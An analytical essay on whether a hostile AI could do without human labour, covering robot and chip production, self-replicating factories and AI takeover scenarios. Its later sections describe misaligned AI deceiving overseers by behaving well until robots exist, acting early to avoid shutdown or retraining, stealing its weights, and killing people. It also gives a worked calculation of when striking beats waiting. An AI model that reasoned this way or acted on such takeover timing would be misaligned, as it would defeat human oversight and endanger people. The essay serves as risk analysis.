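Full self-sufficiency is an extreme case, so Cotra suggested a weaker milestone, in which an AI population survives with the help of a thousand unskilled people. The people would wear cameras and earpieces so the AI could direct them. Lee agreed that something like this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but thought it would take tens of millions of people, and hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

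Cotra clarified that she had in mind millions of robots, with a few thousand people filling the gaps. Lee still thought that was far too few people. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the other 1%. People also have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors in thousands of places. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed.

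The number of people AIs depend on matters for takeover as well as extinction. Cotra observed that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of volunteers or coerced workers could be enough. Nobody seems to have worked out the number properly. Cotra would like researchers to go through everything involved in producing and running AI, count the people it depends on, and track how the total changes.

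#### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asked the others to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that aren't in any book.

Cotra replied that the AIs might already have this knowledge, because companies could make money by training them on it. Or they might be so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepted that people would try to automate such work but wasn't sure how much they would gain, since he assumed that factories had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly for the unusual ones.

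Collier also argued that chipmaking is profitable enough to automate but depends on thousands of less profitable industries that nobody is in a hurry to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work in these industries, much as language models learned essay writing, coding and conversation all at once. This is the most speculative part of her forecast, because language models learned from a huge supply of existing text and there is no comparable record of people doing physical work.

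Cotra also mentioned a route using tiny self-copying machines, like the ones Yudkowsky imagines, instead of humanoid robots. Lee didn't rule it out but thought it might take decades.

#### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee would both watch humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a very good robotic hand for $100 million, because if so, the obstacle is cost rather than knowledge. If general-purpose robots made no progress, she would expect that route to take longer. Lee would look mainly at how many robots there are, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Large numbers of cheap, dependable robots would shift his view even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs.

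Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether other automation would show progress towards self-sufficiency. Cotra would count any replacement of people by machines, including specialised ones. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs and leave the rest to a person, so he would not be impressed until humanoid robots started to replace whole workers.

Lee has the better argument about how slowly physical industries grow, and his 1% is a real obstacle to a world without people. But his examples are companies that had to make a profit while cheap human labour was available. They are weaker evidence about an AI that has no human labour to use instead and can accept slow, clumsy, expensive robots.

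### An AI living on scrap

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has suggested a way for an AI to survive without an economy. In his scenario, everyone on Earth dies, leaving one AI running on a single chip connected to a solar panel. It is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and controls two robots remotely. Each time the robots bring back another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from parts they find. Byrnes thinks the AI would take a long time to learn to make its own chips, but would have all the time it needed.

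When Byrnes described this in an online discussion, his opponent said that such equipment depends on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months, with the grid collapsing within days and the generators breaking down soon after. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The opponent said he had missed this, and agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

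He may have conceded too much. "Weeks or months" is certainly too short for the panel, which can last 30 years, and for most chips. Data from Titan also support Byrnes's suggestion that an AI could make its chips last by cooling them carefully. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) notes that Titan's failures were related to how well heat escaped, and *SSH-Net* found that GPUs at the top of a cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom. But weeks or months could easily be right for the two robots.

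Suppose each robot breaks down once a week on average, like the one in Lee's example, and the other takes a day to repair it. The chance that the second robot also breaks down during that day is

1 − e^(−1/7) ≈ 0.13

so about one repair in eight ends with two broken robots and nobody to fix them. At that rate, the AI would lose both within about five weeks on average. If each robot ran for a year between breakdowns, the chance per repair would fall to 0.3%, and the pair would last about 180 years, as long as they had parts. Having ten robots at the start would also help enormously. So the scenario depends heavily on how reliable the robots are and how many the AI has when people disappear.

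How long an AI could run also depends on how much hardware each copy needs. Byrnes assumes one chip. A solar panel produces about a sixth of its rated power on average, so a 700-watt chip running continuously needs about eleven 400-watt panels, roughly enough to cover a house roof, and batteries for the night. A one-terabyte model on an eight-chip, 10-kilowatt server needs about 150 panels and two large electric-car batteries. Byrnes says the AI could find decent GPUs in every house on the street, but a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory holds only about a sixtieth of such a model. His scenario therefore doesn't fit today's largest models, though it would fit much better if future ones were small enough to run on a single chip, as he expects.

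Robot dexterity matters because the AI has to collect everything. Byrnes points to fingerless robots that students built for about $20,000. When a person controls them, they can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. This supports Cotra's view that brains are the main limit, since the same clumsy body can do much more under human control. But cooking in a tidy kitchen is easier than taking a solar panel off a wet roof. A typical panel weighs about 20 kilograms, far more than Unitree's G1 can lift.

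Spare parts would limit a large AI population much more than a small one. With 10,000 chips running and 9% failing each year, the AI would need 900 replacements a year. A stock of a million unused chips would cover that for about 1,100 years, though they would corrode long before then. If it ran all one million chips at once, it would lose 90,000 in the first year and have no spares. Robot parts would be harder to find, because there are few humanoids to take apart. Factories have more than four million industrial robots, but most of their motors are the wrong size for a humanoid, so the AI would have to design new robots around whatever parts it found.

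## How fast could machines build more machines?

An AI that relied on scrap to maintain its machines would eventually run out of motors that fit. To outgrow what people had left behind, or to build a robot force while people were still around, it would need machines that could make more machines. How fast this machine industry could grow depends on how many of its own parts it can make and how long it takes to double in size.

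### From von Neumann to a factory on the Moon

In the 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine needs a description of itself, but because the description is part of the machine, it seemed that it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann solved this by using the description in two ways. The machine reads an instruction tape and builds whatever the tape describes. Then it copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Living cells do much the same with DNA.

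In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) describe John von Neumann's simplest design for a self-replicating machine, which sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, throws it back if it's the wrong one, and otherwise attaches it. Because the parts are supplied, how much the machine achieves depends on what they are. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot to finish a copy of itself, which is a much easier job than starting from rock.

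In the summer of 1980, a team working with NASA designed a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" to the moon. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), some of the seed's robots would melt the soil into paving while others mined. Chemical plants would extract the elements, workshops would turn them into parts, and more robots would assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. In a year, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components. Freitas and Zachary called these numbers crude estimates, and NASA never built the factory.

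If each factory took a year to copy itself, after a year of setting up, one factory would become 512 after ten years, making about 51,000 tons a year in total. Freitas and Zachary also considered factories that work together. One factory takes a year to build a second, two take six months to build a third, and three take four months to build a fourth. Their number then grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of twofold. They make about a million tons a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18, which was roughly the world's industrial output at the time. A modest change in the growth rate therefore makes the forecast output about 20 times larger within a decade.

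### Closure

Those totals assume that the factory can make all its own parts. Closure is the share it can actually make. Freitas and Zachary apply the idea to energy and information as well as matter. An AI clever enough to run the factory would supply the information, which might otherwise have to come from people on Earth, but the factory would still need a source of physical parts such as ball bearings.

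Suppose a factory makes a share *c* of the mass of each new machine and imports the rest. Every tonne of output then needs 1 − *c* tonnes of imports, so with *S* tonnes of imports a year

output ≤ S/(1 − c)

With 10 tonnes of imports a year, a factory with 90% closure can make 100 tonnes of machinery, and one with 99% closure can make 1,000. Studies from the time of the NASA project estimated closure at 90% to 96% for some kinds of space manufacturing, so each tonne of imports would yield 10 to 25 tonnes of machinery.

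A growing industry still depends on its suppliers, even at high closure. If imports stay fixed, the factory adds the same tonnage every year. To double every year, it has to double its imports every year too. At 96% closure, the lunar factory would need 4 tons of imports for its first copy, but 1,024 such factories would need about 4,100 tons a year to keep doubling. If imports stop, the formula gives zero output for any closure below 100% once stocks run out. For an AI on Earth, those imports could be parts from factories that people run. An AI with a 99% closed industry could therefore become very powerful while people kept supplying it, but be unable to build anything complete soon after they died.

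Freitas and Zachary call the missing items "vitamin parts", because a factory needs only small amounts but can't do without them. They list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The balls in a good bearing are round to within a fraction of a micrometre, and the machines that grind them themselves run on bearings. Chemicals for chipmaking may have to be pure to a few parts per billion. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that complete closure means making not only the parts but also all the tools that make them.

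Each new tool may need parts that the factory can't yet make. If making 100 kinds of part requires tools with 50 new kinds, and those require another 25, and so on, the list of parts ends at about 200 kinds, but if every 100 kinds require another 100, it never ends. Freitas and Zachary thought the list could end for a real design, since the world's industries already make all the machines they use. But those industries employ billions of people, and nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. A chip factory is especially hard to include in a small one because it doesn't shrink to match.

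Closure by mass is a poor guide to how hard it is to make the parts machines can't yet make for themselves, but it shows why stockpiling those parts could work so well. If a 50-kilogram robot contains half a kilogram of electronics, then 1,000 tonnes of electronics, which would fit in one warehouse, would be enough for two million robots. An AI with that stockpile could put off making chips for years.

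### Robots in use today

Robots have been making robots for more than forty years. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where robots would build other robots with about 100 people supervising. Freitas and Zachary expected such factories to make robots cheaper, which would increase demand and lead to still more automation.

That process has been slow. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years. Demand probably limits this growth more than production does, because a factory that buys a robot arm usually has to program it for one job and arrange everything else around it. Most of these robots are fixed arms that can't leave their stations to mine ore or repair a power line.

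Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that about 16,000 were made in 2025. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) puts Chinese production at 14,400, or about 80% of the world total, which implies that about 18,000 were made worldwide.

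Estimates of global humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100, in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), to more than 22,000, in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). The higher estimate comes from the research firm Counterpoint, which put shipments for the first nine months at more than 38,000. Companies also disagree about what counts as a humanoid, since some of the robots have wheels instead of legs.

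Few of these humanoid robots work in factories. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) breaks down Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year. Entertainment accounted for 33.6% of shipments, research and collecting training data for 27%, and guiding visitors for 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots. The firm behind the lower estimate says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, but "commercial" probably includes greeting customers.

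Humanoid robots still do a narrow range of work in factories. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that wheeled robots from the Chinese company Agibot load machines and do assembly work at electronics and car-parts firms. But Counterpoint considers manufacturing and warehouse use to be at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Shipment figures don't show how often a person has to step in when a robot drops something. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says humanoids also have to match the speed, energy use and maintenance costs of ordinary automation to compete with it.

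### Parts and factories

If someone made a humanoid that could do most manual jobs, demand would be enormous. Denain and Rivière examined what would then limit production. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement at a joint. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings wouldn't limit production, because manufacturers already make them in huge quantities for other industries.

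A typical humanoid in their analysis needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million a year, which is enough for

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000

humanoids. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, at four per robot and 2 million a year. That is about eight times the rate at which companies shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, but it assumes that no other industry gets any reducers. More dexterous hands would need extra ones, and very small ones.

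The supply of reducers looks like a limit that manufacturers could raise in a few years. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, whereas chips need nanometres, and a reducer factory doesn't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could quadruple by 2030 under roughly current plans, and grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

A robot factory could be built in six to nine months in China with unlimited money, but Western countries usually take two years or more unless they convert an existing car plant. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take roughly 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

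Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies to see how far production could speed up in a new one. American output of fighter aircraft grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. If demand for humanoid robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

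These figures are based on factories run by people and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so a capable AI might beat them. Drone production would be faster to expand than humanoid production. In the same analysis, it could grow from about 16 million drones in 2025 to between 100 and 200 million a year by the end of 2030. An AI that wanted only to do damage would therefore have less reason to wait for humanoids than one that wanted to replace human workers.

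### The chip supply chain

An advanced AI chip is the hardest vitamin part to make. Companies purify silicon, grow it into a large crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. A fabrication plant, or fab, then coats each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, etches the pattern and adds new material. Repeating these steps for all the layers takes about three months. Other plants cut the wafer into chips and package them with stacks of memory made in separate fabs.

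The machines that project the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. According to *The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, a machine fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser, turning it into a plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors polished almost to the level of single atoms direct the light onto the wafer. dnhkng also reports that a machine costs $180 million to $380 million, that ASML depends on more than 5,000 suppliers, and that the technology took 17 years and over €6 billion to develop.

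According to the essay, a leading fab costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips, took about that long with its first Arizona fab, starting construction in 2021 and volume production in late 2024.

The unwritten skills that Lee described also matter. TSMC and Samsung both buy ASML's machines and hire thousands of highly trained engineers, yet dnhkng reports that more than 90% of TSMC's most advanced chips worked in 2025, compared with about 50% of Samsung's. The essay attributes the gap to such skills, for example knowing that one tool runs slightly hot and needs different settings.

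From this, dnhkng concludes that a superintelligent AI would depend on human industry for at least 10 to 20 years, and that it couldn't end this dependence by taking control, because experts wouldn't share their knowledge with a conqueror. The dependence is real, but these facts don't establish that it would last that long or that experts would refuse to cooperate. Engineers under governments they hate usually still go to work. An AI that controlled a country without wrecking its economy could keep the chip fabs running with their existing staff.

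The comparison with Samsung also doesn't show what would happen in a fab with no experienced engineers, because Samsung has plenty of them too. A drop in yield from 90% to 50% cuts the number of working chips per wafer by less than half, which an AI could tolerate. But the first wafers from a fab run by newcomers might contain no working chips.

#### Could AI shorten the chain?

ASML spent 17 years finding out whether EUV machines could work at all. An AI starting now would know that they do, and it might have the designs or the machines themselves. Copying them is still hard. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip.

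Companies may also train AI on the unwritten skills, as Cotra expects. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Cotra said TSMC wasn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she foresaw for AI chips, and Clara Collier said a shortage of trained people is one of the main obstacles to building fabs in the United States. So people may teach AI the most important skills it lacks long before any AI tries to take them.

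Faster learning wouldn't remove all the waiting. If a wafer takes three months to make, an engineer who tests one change at a time on finished chips can try only four a year. An AI could test many changes at once and measure wafers partway through, but it would still need several rounds of tests.

#### Could it manage with older chips?

An AI might also avoid the hardest part of the chain, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. TSMC used an older kind of lithography to make Nvidia's A100, the type of chip in the Yandex data centres that Ukraine attacked, although dnhkng writes that every advanced chip depends on EUV. China's SMIC also makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV, because export controls keep it from buying the machines.

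Older chips are slower and less efficient, but still usable. For the arithmetic that language models mostly use, Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second at 400 watts, and the later H100 at 989 trillion at 700 watts. An AI limited to A100s would need about three times as many chips and 1.8 times as much electricity for the same work. That would ruin a company competing on price, but an AI with no competitors left could probably tolerate it.

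The chips that control a robot's motors use decades-old manufacturing processes, and fabs in many countries can make them. A fleet of robots that ran its AI in a distant data centre could grow without many new accelerators, but it would need a communications link that an enemy could jam. Existing accelerators would also last for years, which could leave time to build a fab.

Older fabs still depend on a supply chain for ultrapure chemicals, large wafers and lithography machines with many thousands of parts. But *The Silicon Leash* gives its estimate of 10 to 20 years for maintaining production of the most advanced chips on Earth, which an AI wouldn't need to survive.

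### How fast could an automated economy grow?

The best-known estimate of what would happen if robots could do all physical work is "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford. They expected three stages. First, AI would direct human workers better, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology, the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology would lead to machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

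*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also arrives at about a year. Damon Binder is a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and Forethought credits him with one of its methods, so his result isn't independent confirmation. He starts with 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the machines and buildings that each industry uses, replaces the workers with robots and chips, and calculates how fast the whole system could expand if it put its output into making more of itself. Von Neumann also worked out the mathematics for this calculation.

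A simple case shows why the answer can be so short. Suppose mines, power stations and factories worth $1 million can turn out $700,000 of new ones each year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the new ones start work immediately, the total grows by a factor of

e^0.7 ≈ 2.0

in a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories would have no one to staff them. Binder finds that allowing for construction delays still gives a doubling time well under two years. If people or anyone else consumed half the output, it would be about 20 months.

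Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes his result, since they are a small part of total output. That is a good answer to the objection that robots will cost too much. It doesn't address whether enough of them can be made, because the tables record how much each industry buys but not how long an AI would take to learn the work. The tables also predate the use of EUV machines in mass production.

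Binder assumes that an AI can do every job a person can do remotely, and he argues that such an AI could control robots well. People with two-pronged hook prostheses can farm and weld, which suggests that clumsy hands are enough for a lot of work. This is better evidence than a robot demonstration in a tidy kitchen, although prosthesis users also have working shoulders and backs, and most have another hand.

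Even with such an AI, growth would start slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. At first, factories might employ more people than they do now. An AI that planned to do without people would therefore depend on them heavily while its industry was growing most visibly.

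Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The closure formula gives the same figure, with human labour in place of imports: 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If people had to do only Lee's last 1%, production could grow up to 100-fold, provided they could be wherever the work was. Lee's objection is therefore a weak argument against an industrial boom, but production would still stop if everyone died, because nobody could do that 1%.

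### From a million robots to a billion

Growing from one million robots to one billion is a 1,000-fold increase, which takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The total time depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | One million to one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | An assumption, for comparison | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | Binder and Forethought, full automation | 10 years |
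| 20 months | Binder, with half of output consumed | about 17 years |
| 8 years | Industrial robots in use, 2025 growth | 80 years |

At the rate companies are shipping humanoid robots, the world will have somewhat under 100,000 of them at the end of 2026. That number would have to double three or four times to reach the million that this calculation starts from.

Half of the billion robots would come from the last doubling. At 50 kilograms each, those 500 million robots would weigh 25 million tonnes, less than 2% of the steel the world makes in a year, so there would be enough metal. But if they were humanoids like those in Denain and Rivière's analysis, they would need 3 billion planetary reducers, a thousand times what the world makes now. With a one-year doubling time, factories would have to produce all of those reducers in the final year.

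Construction delays make the fastest growth rates much harder to believe. If the number of robots doubles every year, it grows 1.6-fold during construction of a robot factory that takes eight months to build, and 16-fold during construction of a chip fab that takes four years. The fab's builders therefore have to plan for 16 times the current need. That would be an extraordinary gamble for a company, though perhaps not for an AI that controlled the whole economy.

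If the number of robots doubled every three months, there would be 65,536 times as many by the time the same fab opened. Nobody could build enough capacity to supply them all with chips, and a stockpile would soon run out. Growth that fast would need a way of making machines without such factories, such as the molecular machines Yudkowsky imagines.

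## Would a hostile AI act before it had robots?

Robots would probably take years to multiply, so a hostile AI would have to choose between waiting for them and acting with what it had. Its choice would affect how long people had to stop it and whether they noticed anything suspicious in that time.

### Three possible orders of events

An AI could cooperate until robots were widespread and only then turn on people. At first it would need only their trust, but by the time it attacked, it would need control of enough robots, factories and power stations to do without human workers. Until then, people could stop it by switching it off or retraining it, but they would have little reason to while it behaved well. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that a misaligned AI with long-term goals might behave well long after its release, because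 openly seeking power wouldn't yet be worth the risk of getting caught.

The AI could also seize control early and keep people working. It would need a hold over whoever gives the orders, such as a government and its army, and a way to stop anyone from switching it off, but it wouldn't need robots. Alexey Turchin says in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could rule the world without robots and without killing people, by enslaving them. People could go on resisting long after the AI took power, because it would depend on them every day. Power-station workers could walk out, and technicians could sabotage the data centres. The AI would have to prevent this with threats, rewards or lies for as long as it needed the workers.

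A hostile AI might not need people for long. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would only slow a superintelligence down. Its example is chess, where a person working with an AI plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Because chess involves no physical work, the example suggests that an AI would stop needing people's advice long before it stopped needing their labor, but not that it could do without electricians before it had robots as good as electricians.

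Finally, the AI could kill most people first and build the infrastructure it needed afterwards. It would need a weapon capable of this, and a refuge with chips, a power source and some robots. It could start without a chip factory if it had good reason to think it could build one before its chips wore out. People's best chance to stop it would be before it used the weapon, since the survivors would be scattered and busy staying alive. But the AI's survival would depend on repairs and manufacturing that it had never practised, which is why AI Impacts thought such an attack would be suicidal. An AI that didn't care about surviving wouldn't need the refuge.

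Automation would make any of these plans easier. Carlsmith points out that, other things being equal, an AI could control automated factories, vehicles, weapons and power grids much more easily than ones that need human labour. An AI that breaks into the software of an automated warehouse can direct every machine in it at once, whereas in a warehouse with 500 workers it has to get 500 people to obey, any of whom may question its orders or leave. Carlsmith thinks general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing are especially important, because an AI could use them to make and do many different things. However, the AI would have to get past the security of the time, and owners may be able to switch the equipment off remotely.

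### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

Waiting has advantages for an AI that still depends on human labour. Companies are already trying to build robots that can do most jobs, so the AI wouldn't have to pay for them or reveal its plans to get them. Turchin thinks that if every household owned a robot, an AI might have the same advantages as it would with molecular machines, including surprise. An AI with goals for the distant future would also lose little by waiting a few years.

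People might trust the AI more while it waits. This happens in AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. Its AI waits a long time before attacking because gathering more power makes success more certain, and every week without treachery makes people more confident that it is safe.

The main argument for acting early is that the AI might lose its chance by waiting. Its developers might shut it down, replace it with a newer model, or notice a problem and retrain it to have different goals. Retraining would be nearly as bad for the AI's plans as a shutdown, because nothing would then pursue the old goals.

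Another AI might also take over first, or grow strong enough to interfere. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions stopping people from creating other AIs as a reason for an AI to kill them sooner. An AI that controlled the data centres could do that without killing anyone, by refusing to train a competitor. One reply to the essay put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%.

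A war between people could also destroy a hostile AI, even one that nobody suspected. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that if the United States were clearly going to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider attacking American data centres.

### A timing example

Some invented numbers show how an AI might weigh these risks. Suppose it has a 30% chance of taking over if it acts now and an 80% chance once it has robots. In each year that it waits, there is a 20% chance that something stops it. It gets through *t* years with probability 0.8 to the power *t*, so waiting is better than acting now if

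0.8 × 0.8ᵗ > 0.3

which gives

t < ln(0.3 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln(0.8) ≈ 4.4 years

Waiting therefore pays only if the robots arrive within about 4.4 years.

| Robots arrive after | Chance of success if the AI waits |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% |
| 3 years | 41% |
| 4.4 years | 30% |
| 10 years | 9% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and changing them changes the answer a lot. If the yearly chance of being stopped were 5%, waiting up to 19 years would still be better for the AI than acting now. If its chance of success now were only 1%, the limit would be nearly 20 years, even with a 20% yearly risk of being stopped. On the original numbers, waiting for self-sufficient AI would be a mistake if it took ten years, and Lee's median forecast was 50 years when he and Cotra compared forecasts. But an AI might improve its chances with far fewer robots than self-sufficiency would require.

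A model that its developer is likely to replace soon has less reason to wait. With an 80% chance of replacement each year, the limit falls from 4.4 years to about seven months. If weak AIs had such goals, they might therefore make early attempts that mostly failed. Carlsmith calls such failures "warning shots" and would prefer them to come early, while they are easy to control, but he warns against relying on them. An AI clever enough to see the benefits of power may also be clever enough to see that an attempt would fail, so the period of clumsy attempts could be short or never happen.

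The formula also assumes that once an AI decides to wait, it can't change its mind. But if it learned that people were about to shut it down, it could act at once and still have its 30% chance. If it got such a warning half the time, waiting would be the better choice for up to 6.6 years. If it always got one, it would never lose by waiting. Developers therefore have a reason to keep any shutdown plans off computers that the AI can read.

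### Would anyone attack a robot build-up?

Turchin argues that if an AI built ordinary robots and factories, people would see them and attack before they were complete, whereas nobody would notice molecular machines until it was too late. But he also describes a plan that doesn't need molecular machines, in which the AI secretly takes over one country through human puppets, spends about a year building robots there, mostly underground, and then attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

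Turchin accepts that the country would be most vulnerable during the build-up and that the build-up could be difficult to hide. Hiding it looks close to impossible at the scale he thinks is needed, which is a robot industry about the size of the world economy. Reaching that size would take two doublings for a country that starts with a quarter of the world's industry, and between five and six for one that starts with 2%. If each doubling took a year, the build-up would last at least two years, and satellites could probably see its waste heat even if the factories were underground. Turchin adds that other AIs might use the delay to take over other countries.

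An AI may not have to hide its robots if people want them. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones for robot factories and waive regulations there. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high wages. The AI gives them detailed instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Anyone who bombed those factories would be attacking the United States or China.

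Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, makes a similar point in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on Astral Codex Ten. He recalls people arguing in about 2005 that nobody would ever let an AI interact with a factory. He now expects investors to compete to build automated factories. The record number of robots in factories and the rapid growth in humanoid shipments suggest he is right about the investors. Russia and Ukraine do bomb each other's drone factories, but because an enemy owns them.

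Turchin's argument therefore works only if people recognise the build-up as hostile, or if it frightens a rival country. In AI 2027, the zones also produce new weapons, and the rest of the world watches in horror without attacking. In reality, other countries might attack, since Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centres in 2026. American and Chinese nuclear weapons would deter most attackers, however.

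### The order of events in two scenarios

AI 2027 has two endings, and in the one where the United States keeps racing China, nearly everyone dies. By December 2027 a misaligned AI called Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down. So it instead gives officials excellent advice, trades favours and makes itself indispensable. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call that December probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

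The robots come afterwards, with production reaching a million a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese rival agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, which people believe will serve both countries. In mid-2030 the successor kills most people with biological weapons and the survivors with drones. People thus lose control a year before robots are plentiful and two and a half years before the attack.

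The scenario's robot build-up is implausibly fast. It reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about a year after the AI wins officials' trust. Denain and Rivière thought that, even with a surge in demand, 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible only by the end of 2030. The scenario includes other kinds of robots and has superintelligent managers, which might explain some of the difference. A slower build-up would make the AI depend on people for longer, but people wouldn't necessarily regain control, because in the story they lose it through politics.

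Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, kills people much earlier. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how Sable steals a copy of its own weights, runs it on 2,000 GPUs and spends months gathering money and human helpers. It promotes robotics research and has a helper put advanced robots in a remote barn. It also sabotages rival AI companies, but can't reach some military laboratories whose computers have no outside connection.

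Sable responds to the threat from those laboratories by causing a pandemic that gives people cancer. Each patient needs an individual treatment, which a smaller version of Sable can design, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. This lets Sable choose whom to save, including the workers who maintain its data centres. A tenth of humanity is dead within six months, and the shortage of workers ends resistance to automation. As more people die, humanoid robots replace them. Humanity goes extinct later, after Sable has made itself far more intelligent and built molecular machines.

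| | AI 2027, race ending | Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
|---|---|---|
| Why the AI attacks when it does | People are in the way of its expansion | It fears rival AIs |
| Robots when mass killing starts | At least 18 million | Few under its control |
| Who then maintains its computers | Robots | Surviving people, later joined by robots |
| People's last good chance to stop it | December 2027, before the robot boom | Probably before the pandemic |
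| How people die out | In one attack, with drones killing survivors | Over years, perhaps partly as a side effect of industry |

Sable avoids the suicide problem by killing only some people at first and making the rest depend on it. But this plan could easily fail. The virus has to work almost exactly as designed, and the pandemic must not shut down the power stations or chip factories. People also have to trust treatments designed by an AI, even though the researcher who released the virus claims that an AI gave him the idea.

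*Resources for Part II*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book's Sable story isn't a prediction and that any particular path becomes unlikely after a few choices, though many could lead to the same end. AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and made Sable more like today's language models. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the danger doesn't necessarily depend on a major breakthrough in how AI works.

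A review in Lawfare criticizes the book for not settling whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That criticism also applies to AI 2027, where people come close to stopping the AI. In October 2027, researchers suspect that Agent-5's predecessor is working against them, and a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. Both stories show how an AI might take over before it had many robots, but we can't learn from them how likely that is.

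### Losing control without an attack

People might also lose control without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose their influence even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI deliberately sought power. People and institutions would only have to follow their own incentives. A company might let an AI choose its suppliers because a competitor had cut costs that way, and a ministry might let one draft regulations because officials couldn't keep up with the company. Each decision might be sensible, but together they could leave nobody able to run the economy without AI.

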